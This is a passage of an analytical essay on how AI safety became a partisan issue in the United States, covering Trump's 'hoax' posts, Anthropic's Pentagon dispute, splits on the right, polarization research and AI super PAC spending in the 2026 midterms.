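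The commentator Anton Leicht asks why Sacks attacks effective altruists so often, when populists who worry about jobs are far more hostile to technology. Leicht thinks the alignment community may be the least left-wing and most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents. He concedes that the community has made mistakes, including hasty political alliances, and that old quarrels in Silicon Valley play a part. But he thinks effective altruists are a safe target because there are none among Republican politicians, whereas dismissing worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same way would start a fight with powerful Republicans.

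This is an interpretation of Sacks's motives, but it explains his choice of target better than ideology does. The American Conservative took a similar view in September 2026, calling effective altruism a "boogeyman" that the White House could blame for any doubts about unrestrained AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The label had its most serious consequences in February 2026, in a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

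On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left, woke". Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a status normally meant for suppliers that could give a foreign adversary access to military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

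The government had a serious argument that the elected president and Congress, not Amodei, should decide how the armed forces fight. Conservatives and socialists both have reason to fear a private company that can switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. Anthropic answered that any supplier may decline a contract and that the Pentagon could buy from another company, as it did when OpenAI agreed to terms hours later.

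Anthropic's two conditions are not inherently left-wing. Libertarian Republicans have opposed domestic surveillance for decades, and the worry about autonomous weapons is partly an engineering judgement, since a system that misidentifies targets also endangers its own side. But the dispute made it harder to separate alignment from ordinary politics, because the best-known company associated with the field was now openly at odds with a Republican president.

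### Trump's "hoax"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies supported him. Trump responded in Ireland the next day by calling people who wanted a slowdown a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

RedState's *Trump: AI Doom Talk Mirrors Russia and Impeachment Hoaxes* (2026) reproduces three of Trump's Truth Social posts from 14 September. In one, he compared the idea that AI could destroy humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, he claimed that the people who fear AI and object to data centres "are the same people" who had warned about climate change. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes a further post, in which Trump said the only guardrail AI needed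 was a strong and smart president. He added that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad things.

In another post that month, Trump blamed the "AI Hoax" on "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*. In a 21 September post, which appears in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he repeated the comparison with global warming and promised that the Justice Department would rein in AI if necessary.

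Trump's allies supported him, but they didn't all make the same claim:

- Sacks repeated the word "hoax" and described an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public.
- Mike Johnson said Trump meant that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.
- Vance told reporters on 14 September that the companies' request for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". Later that week he compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein and told them to stop if they were really building a monster. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) detects a sliver of distance from Trump in these remarks, though not in the policy that would follow from them.

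Johnson's version is much weaker than Trump's. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction can also think that people will probably survive, just as a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing will probably land.

Conservative broadcasters repeated the comparison with climate change and added one with the Covid pandemic. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, a reprint from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, quotes Ben Shapiro and four Fox hosts. One of them, Will Cain, argued that fear had set nuclear power back by half a century. His comparison is the best, because exaggerated fear of a technology can do lasting harm.

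RedState concluded more broadly that people who predict disaster are generally wrong. That is a fair reason to start sceptical. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so we would see only failed ones whether the danger was large or small. Climate change is also a bad example of a false alarm, since the world has warmed roughly as climate scientists projected.

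The claim that these are "the same people" is also wrong. The September warnings came from the heads and employees of AI companies, and Musk had been Trump's biggest donor. Republican voters were more worried than Democratic voters until about 2024. The New Republic mentions an August survey in which 75 percent of the public opposed having a data centre in their community. Opposition that broad must include many people who never worried about the climate.

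On 29 September, 15 days after the first "hoax" posts, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

Auditors would seem unnecessary if the danger were a hoax. Trump's supporters could reply that he never objected to companies restraining themselves, only to laws that would slow them down. If that is his view, he and Amodei mainly disagree about who should restrain AI companies and how firmly, and the "hoax" posts exaggerate the disagreement.

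### Do rules help the largest companies?

Regulatory capture is the critics' best argument, and it matters whatever the politics of alignment researchers. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they wanted less competition. Andreessen cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

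Rules can help large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $10 million a year for audits. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Licensing can do more harm, because large companies have the lawyers and experts to influence the standards. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would also disadvantage anyone who publishes a model for download, since nobody can recall the copies.

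A joint slowdown may also amount to cartel behavior, since competitors would be agreeing to release better products less often. AI companies have suggested waiving some antitrust rules so that they can coordinate on safety. Ted Cruz opposed this at a Senate hearing that September, joking that anyone about to destroy the world could just not do it. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* similarly points out that the companies already control their own research schedules. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But a company that stops alone may let a rival take the lead, so Amodei wants rules that bind everyone.

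Lawmakers can avoid much of the harm to start-ups by exempting them. California's law on advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. This exemption weakens Sacks's charge that Anthropic's lobbying harms small companies. However, the law could still hurt a medium-sized rival, and the largest companies could still shape the standards.

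The critics also disagree about what regulation would do. Vance suspects that AI companies want regulation because they would gain from it. Trump asked when any industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If regulation would bankrupt AI companies, it can hardly be a scheme to enrich them. Large companies' behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because some have lobbied hard against the rules that supposedly favour them.

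People outside the right also distrust these companies. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in a statement quoted by Truthout that people "can't really trust anything" the industry's billionaires say. But Greer believes the technology is dangerous and wants strict rules, with independent experts and affected communities helping to write them. Vance starts from the same distrust and reaches nearly opposite conclusions. The possibility of regulatory capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who writes the rules and whom they exempt, but it doesn't settle how great the danger is.

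### Three camps on the right

Many conservatives also want to restrain AI, so Trump's label would apply to them too if that were enough to put someone on the left. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides the American right into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large group in between.

The sceptics are mostly populists and religious conservatives, including Senator Josh Hawley and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They fear that AI will take jobs, harm children and give a few companies great power. Many remember how globalisation closed American factories and expect AI to put other people out of work. Steve Bannon, also in this camp, calls the result "technofeudalism". These sceptics see conservatism as protecting families, work and local communities from forces that would break them up, including market forces. The magazine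 considers them arguably the most conservative camp, because they want to conserve an existing order.

Religion gives some conservatives another reason for caution about AI. According to *The American Conservative*, Christian social thought influences many sceptics, who welcomed the Pope's recent encyclical on the dangers of AI, *Magnifica humanitas*. Some evangelicals hold a position very close to the alignment community's. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

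The techno-optimists are the tech right, including Sacks and Andreessen. They believe any delay could let China win the AI race, so they want a federal law that overrides state laws. They also tend to equate the interests of America's biggest AI companies with the country's. In their view, conservatives should defend free enterprise and national strength, so the real threat is officials who would restrict both. This is the smallest camp, but it has money and access to the White House. Leicht adds that it brings few voters, which makes it weaker on issues many people care about.

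A sceptic and an optimist both compare AI to a train but draw opposite conclusions. Brad Littlejohn, who advises a socially conservative group on AI policy, describes a runaway train whose builders can't say where it is going. Ball, whom the magazine calls perhaps the optimists' most eloquent spokesman, describes a train that can lay its own tracks, and finds the prospect exciting.

Most elected Republicans fall between the optimists and the sceptics. They favour business and growth and usually side with the optimists, but will make easy concessions. Many respond to anger about data centres by asking the owners to pay more for electricity, without supporting the sceptics' stricter bills. The American Conservative places Cruz in this group as someone sincerely trying to balance the arguments, and suggests that many of his colleagues may know little about AI.

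At a summit that Andreessen's firm hosted in March 2025, Vance called himself a proud member of both the populist and techno-optimist tribes. He argued that new technology could raise workers' wages if the country stopped relying on cheap foreign labour. A populist could answer that wages would rise only if the technology made workers more productive without replacing them.

Both the sceptics and the optimists are also divided among themselves over whether the government should own part of the AI companies. People who want to restrain AI are not necessarily allies of the alignment community. Bannon has called for a slower pace, but he also tells Americans not to trust anything that AI's "oligarchs" say, and that includes Amodei's warnings.

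At the Washington conference he shared with Bernie Sanders, Bannon also complained that supporters of rapid AI development treat anyone who disagrees as a supporter of China. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir, had made a similar accusation in a debate in Dallas during the Republicans' midterm convention that September. He compared complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria" and suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind them. His opponent, Joe Allen, who used to cover transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room* programme, warned the audience about data centres full of "algorithmic immigrants", which he said had already broken out and invaded other companies.

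## Is AI risk becoming a party issue, and can advocates prevent it?

AI is becoming a party issue in the United States, though the parties are still much closer on it than on climate change. In the 2026 midterms, many Democrats ran against data centres and technology billionaires while a Republican president, Donald Trump, was promoting the AI industry. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Extinction came up much less often in the campaign. Advocates who want a law against catastrophic risk still need Republicans, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Trump can veto whatever passes.

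### How an issue acquires a party

Voters can't study every policy, so they often follow politicians they trust. Suppose a Republican who has never thought about licensing AI models hears Trump call it a threat to American business. She may assume that people with her values oppose licensing, and oppose it too. A Democrat who hears the same remark may start to support it. If politicians keep sending these signals, known as elite cues, the public can divide without anyone learning more about the policy. The division lasts because of issue ownership, which means that voters trust one party more to handle a problem. That party gains by raising the problem, while its opponents gain by changing the subject.

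Party cues influence people much more in some contexts than in others, according to *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026). Many experiments that found strong effects used artificial news items. When Skytte tested cues in real news coverage, most people barely changed their views, perhaps because real reports also give readers details of the policy to judge (*The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, 2025). In three survey experiments in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison), people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had shaped its position. Republicans who think technology donors bought Trump's AI policy may therefore be slower to adopt it.

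Nobody seems to have published an experiment that describes the same AI policy to everyone but tells some people that Trump supports it and others that he opposes it. The closest study had no party labels. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy by a fictitious politician, or nothing.

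The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. But the statements didn't push people further apart, and the pessimistic and optimistic ones had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view of the technology. So politicians can argue about AI without dividing the public, at least when the subject is jobs and nobody knows which party they belong to.

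Another experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), did use party labels, but attached them to misuse of AI. Some participants read about deceptive uses by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, about 41 percent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. Reading about deception may have raised that figure, but the result suggests that many Republicans didn't yet think of a ban on AI as a left-wing idea.

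Legislators have kept AI out of party politics before. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. They identify four things that can start a party fight:

- how sponsors define the problem;
- which tools they propose, such as a study or a binding rule;
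- who campaigns for and against the bill;
- which existing policy area it falls into.

A bill on AI in insurance, for example, can be about racial discrimination or about accurate prices, and the first framing is more likely to make legislators think of their party allegiance. The researchers call the search for a friendlier policy area "subsystem shopping". It worked while AI was not yet identified with either party, but became harder once lobbyists were better organised and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it. Only about 2 percent of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, but the case studies support the same conclusion.

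### What climate change shows

Climate change went through this process about thirty years earlier. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. That autumn Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for a treaty anyway, and Republicans and industry groups campaigned against it. Political scientists who surveyed Americans before and after the campaign found that average opinion had hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans disagreed more than before.

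The gap then grew for years. In the late 1990s, just under half of Republicans and about the same share of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. The gap grew mostly because more Democrats became convinced.

Republican and Democratic voters were about 35 points apart on climate change even before the Republican Party united against climate policy. The party's 2008 presidential candidate, John McCain, wanted a limit on carbon emissions, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, made a television advertisement about climate change with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Republicans who warn about AI, such as Josh Hawley, may therefore not be enough to keep Republican voters worried about it.

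Opinion on AI has moved at least as fast. In Pew's yearly question, Republicans led Democrats in concern by 14 points in 2022, and Democrats led by 7 in 2026, a shift of 21 points in four years. But two-thirds of that shift just erased the Republican lead, and the speeds are only roughly comparable because the two polls' questions are so different.

The comparison with climate change fails in several ways. Republicans began as the more worried party on AI, which was never clearly true of climate change. Oil companies mostly played down the danger of their product, whereas heads of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. Climate policy threatened jobs in coal and oil states and raised the price of petrol, so Republican politicians had constituents to defend. Many of them now have constituents who hate data centres. Scientists could also show sceptics a measured warming trend, but nobody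 can watch extinction happen gradually, so evidence may do less to bring the parties back together on AI.

### What opened the gap over AI?

One explanation is that people support powerful technologies more when their own party holds more federal power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion every day, proposes this as a hypothesis for further study. It found that average Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Trump won the election. The swing in answers to Pew's question about confidence in government regulation of AI also fits this explanation well.

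But Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 report, from the middle of Trump's first term, which found that Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. If holding the White House were enough to make a party more supportive of AI, Republicans should have been the more supportive party then too. Something must have connected Trump to AI more closely in his second term than in his first.

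Cues from political leaders could be that connection. They should affect people who follow politics closely first. The change since 2023 is consistent with this, since concern has risen most among liberal Democrats and fallen most among conservative Republicans. There were many cues in 2025, including Vance's speech in Paris and the attempt to override state AI laws. Trump's "hoax" posts can't explain the reversal, because he wrote them in September 2026 and Pew had already measured it in June.

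Republicans also received mixed cues about AI. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described worry about AI as not tied to one party, because some of Trump's prominent allies objected to his support for the industry. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements on AI by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen. The institute is a conservative think tank that wants AI restrained, and it chose the statements, so the comparison may favor its position.

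Democrats may also have turned against AI because they dislike the executives who allied themselves with Trump. The best evidence is that after Anthropic quarrelled with Trump, its reputation hardly differed by party, while OpenAI's differed by 12 points. If Democrats had come to fear AI in general, Anthropic's reputation among them should have suffered too. But Democrats probably learned from politicians and journalists which companies were on Trump's side, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on elite cues.

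Poll dates can't separate the three explanations. Trump won in November 2024, gave David Sacks a White House job in December and had the heads of several technology companies beside him at his inauguration in January. These events are too close together for yearly or even monthly polls to isolate the effect of any one of them. Dates can only rule out causes that came too late, such as the "hoax" posts. A better test would be a Democrat winning the presidency while most technology executives still supported Republicans. If Democrats then became less worried, that would support the White House explanation.

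Differences in work may also contribute to the reversal. *The Politics of AI* finds, using Gallup data, that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have jobs exposed to AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. People's occupations change too slowly to explain the whole reversal. But Democrats may have become more anxious as AI got better at the office work that many of them do.

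The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Trump's return made Republicans more trusting and Democrats less so, and his visible alliance with the industry led both groups to see AI as something he stood for.

### The money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. Each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First, which wanted stricter rules. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

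| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Other counts are lower. Using federal filings, Gage counts $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the side that wants more regulation, including groups outside Public First. Either way, the supporters of regulation spent more. Neither network spent nearly as much as Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

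Leading the Future's record is better mostly because it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. By Gage's count, it chose to enter three competitive general-election races and lost all three. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

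The network's best-known success came in a Democratic primary in New York that June. It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory hurt the network's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

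Most of the money went into such primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October count by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The advertisements didn't always concern AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one from Leading the Future that praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI.

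Party explains the results of Public First's candidates better than AI policy does. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, it backed Scott Singer, a Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary. Singer's loss is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted less regulation of AI.

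Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had an even better record. They targeted 11 candidates they considered too close to the industry, and all 11 lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

### Did AI help Democrats win?

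In the exit polls, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Among those who called them crucial, 66 percent voted for Democrats and 31 percent for Republicans. Two-thirds of all voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

These figures don't show that AI changed many votes. A lifelong Democrat who had seen months of advertisements about data centres could call the issue crucial even if she would have voted the same way without it. Voters can also call any number of issues a major factor, and when pollsters make them choose, AI ranks low. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad regulation of AI, cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 percent of respondents called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of 11 issues.

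Conservative commentators gave more weight to other causes of the wave. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) ranks petrol prices, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and weariness with Trump ahead of AI, though its writer saw more signs in his part of Texas opposing data centres than supporting candidates. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, also ranked the Iran war higher but thought his party's ties to large technology companies had hurt it.

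The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) goes further, noting that Democratic candidates for governor who hadn't supported banning data centres did better than those who had. That comparison is weak because the candidates ran in different states. Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on data centres in Texas, where any Democrat would expect a smaller margin than in a liberal state, and she still beat the Republican governor.

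The clearest votes on the subject were 41 local ballot measures, about half of them in Ohio. Voters went against data centres in 40 of them, though some measures only changed zoning or approval rules. These votes are weak evidence that voters worry about extinction. A homeowner can oppose a data centre because of noise, electricity bills or a secret deal with the council, while thinking that superintelligence is science fiction. If Google builds in Malaysia instead, where it has announced a $15 billion expansion, she gets what she wanted, but the risk of losing control of AI is the same.

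According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of reporting by Politico, advocates succeeded by deliberately translating an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and data centres. It reports that 659 Democratic advertisements mentioned data centres in this election cycle, and none did between 2020 and 2024. Some candidates also talked about extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while they warn that their own product could cause human extinction.

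Democrats seem to have been ahead on AI in September mainly because they were ahead in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better, while 29 percent chose Republicans. That 13-point lead was almost the same as the Democrats' 12-point lead in the race for the House, and well below their 24-point lead on health care, an issue on which voters have favored them for decades. AI also had the largest share of voters with no opinion, 16 percent.

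Annenberg's survey that spring found less of a preference. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI better than Trump, 24 percent of respondents said the two would have done about the same, compared with 7 percent for immigration. ScienceBlog takes this as a sign that neither party has claimed AI as its issue. But Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on the Harris-Trump question. They were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans agreeing. The two questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that people divide more by party when a question about AI names politicians.

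Democrats don't yet have a common AI policy. Their candidates variously wanted to make data centres pay for their own electricity, require local approval for them, end their tax breaks or stop their construction. Rogé Karma of The Atlantic, whom Hot Air quotes, thinks the party doesn't agree on which problems need solving.

### Can advocates keep both parties?

Advocates have tried to win over Republicans, to bring the two sides together in public and, more recently, to stop worrying about party labels.

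AE Studio took the first approach. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes the company's meetings with members of a House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. The company began with technical basics, such as how little developers understand about how their models work, and then gave examples of weak security at AI companies and of Chinese theft of their work. It didn't ask for a policy straight away, and it reports that listeners started to suggest responses themselves once they understood the danger.

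AE Studio preferred a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with little new regulation. It hoped researchers would find a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. If the tax were negative, safer systems would also work better, and companies would adopt them without a law. AE Studio does this kind of research itself and acknowledged that it had hesitated to lobby for it. Its claim of success is also self-reported, and no vote or bill supports it.

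More seriously, an argument about beating China can be used to justify haste. One reader answered it with a dialogue about two drivers speeding towards each other, each sure he can steer well enough to turn away in time. A lawmaker can accept that America must win and forget the part about safety. AE Studio thought Trump was probably sympathetic because he had called "super duper AI" frightening, but two years later he called the danger a hoax while still promising to beat China. The slogan may not even win votes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, as saying that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where Republicans needed it to.

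Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, rejects the AI race. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many officials. He argued that superintelligence would ruin five things the audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on the last four because he had found people oddly unconcerned about extinction. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate and called superintelligence a false god. He asked for a worldwide ban on it and wanted society to treat the people developing it as traitors.

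The talk led to media interviews, including one with Joe Allen of Bannon's *War Room*, and to an argument on LessWrong between Miller and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Miller had told the audience that people who know more about AI generally fear it more. A reader pointed out that thousands of people at AI companies know a lot about it and keep building it. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI *risks*, which is weaker evidence because people who are already worried are more likely to study those risks.

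A talk like this can also win over one side by insulting the other. Miller described AI developers as liberal Bay Area atheists with contempt for religion, and many alignment researchers are also liberal Bay Area atheists. Conservatives who learn to fear AI from him may not trust the people who know most about how to control it. Calling developers traitors could also discourage employees from speaking out, and their warnings are among the movement's most persuasive. But Miller really shares Republicans' values, and AE Studio found that they listened best to people who do.

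Cross-party events such as the Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026 put both sides on the same platform. When Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both want AI restrained, listeners can't use party to decide what to think. But such allies may share little except an opponent. Sanders and Bannon disagree about China, for example, so they could campaign together for years and still oppose each other's bills. Neither speaks for his party's leaders, and moderates might take their agreement as a sign that only extremists care.

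Public First tried the same idea by funding candidates, but some of the Republicans it backed lost. Most of them probably lost because of the Democratic wave rather than their views on AI, but the group still has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it sought. Democrats will now lead the hearings. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas, and Greg Casar wants the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Republicans who see Democrats attack the industry every week will have a strong cue to defend it.

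Some advocates think polarization matters less than the movement supposes. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that a popular cause makes the politicians who adopt it look better and isn't hurt by the association. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on sending federal forces to Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Sanders came out against a company's surveillance cameras, many right-wing social media users agreed with him while still insulting him. Lovely also thinks Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause, and that he will act only if the issue becomes much more prominent, which requires partisans with large audiences. For the same reason, Lovely wants funders to support right-wing groups, and he doubts that many would refuse money because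 the donor also supports the left.

Some Republicans' actions support his view. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor, had courted data centres but ordered a pause before the election. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Climate change is the best counterexample to Lovely's argument. Many climate policies have had majority support for years, yet Republican leaders have opposed them with little political damage because few of their voters rank climate as their top issue. AI is in a similar position for now. Lovely's examples also involve harm that people could see, such as higher prices, and a politician can reverse a tariff after voters have felt its effects. Extinction can't be reversed, so public anger would have to come before the damage. His argument is therefore stronger for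 data centres, which voters already see and dislike.

A pause would also hurt the stock market, which Trump watches closely. On the Thursday after the election, as investors worked out what a Democratic Congress could mean for AI, companies on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange lost about $2.5 trillion in value.
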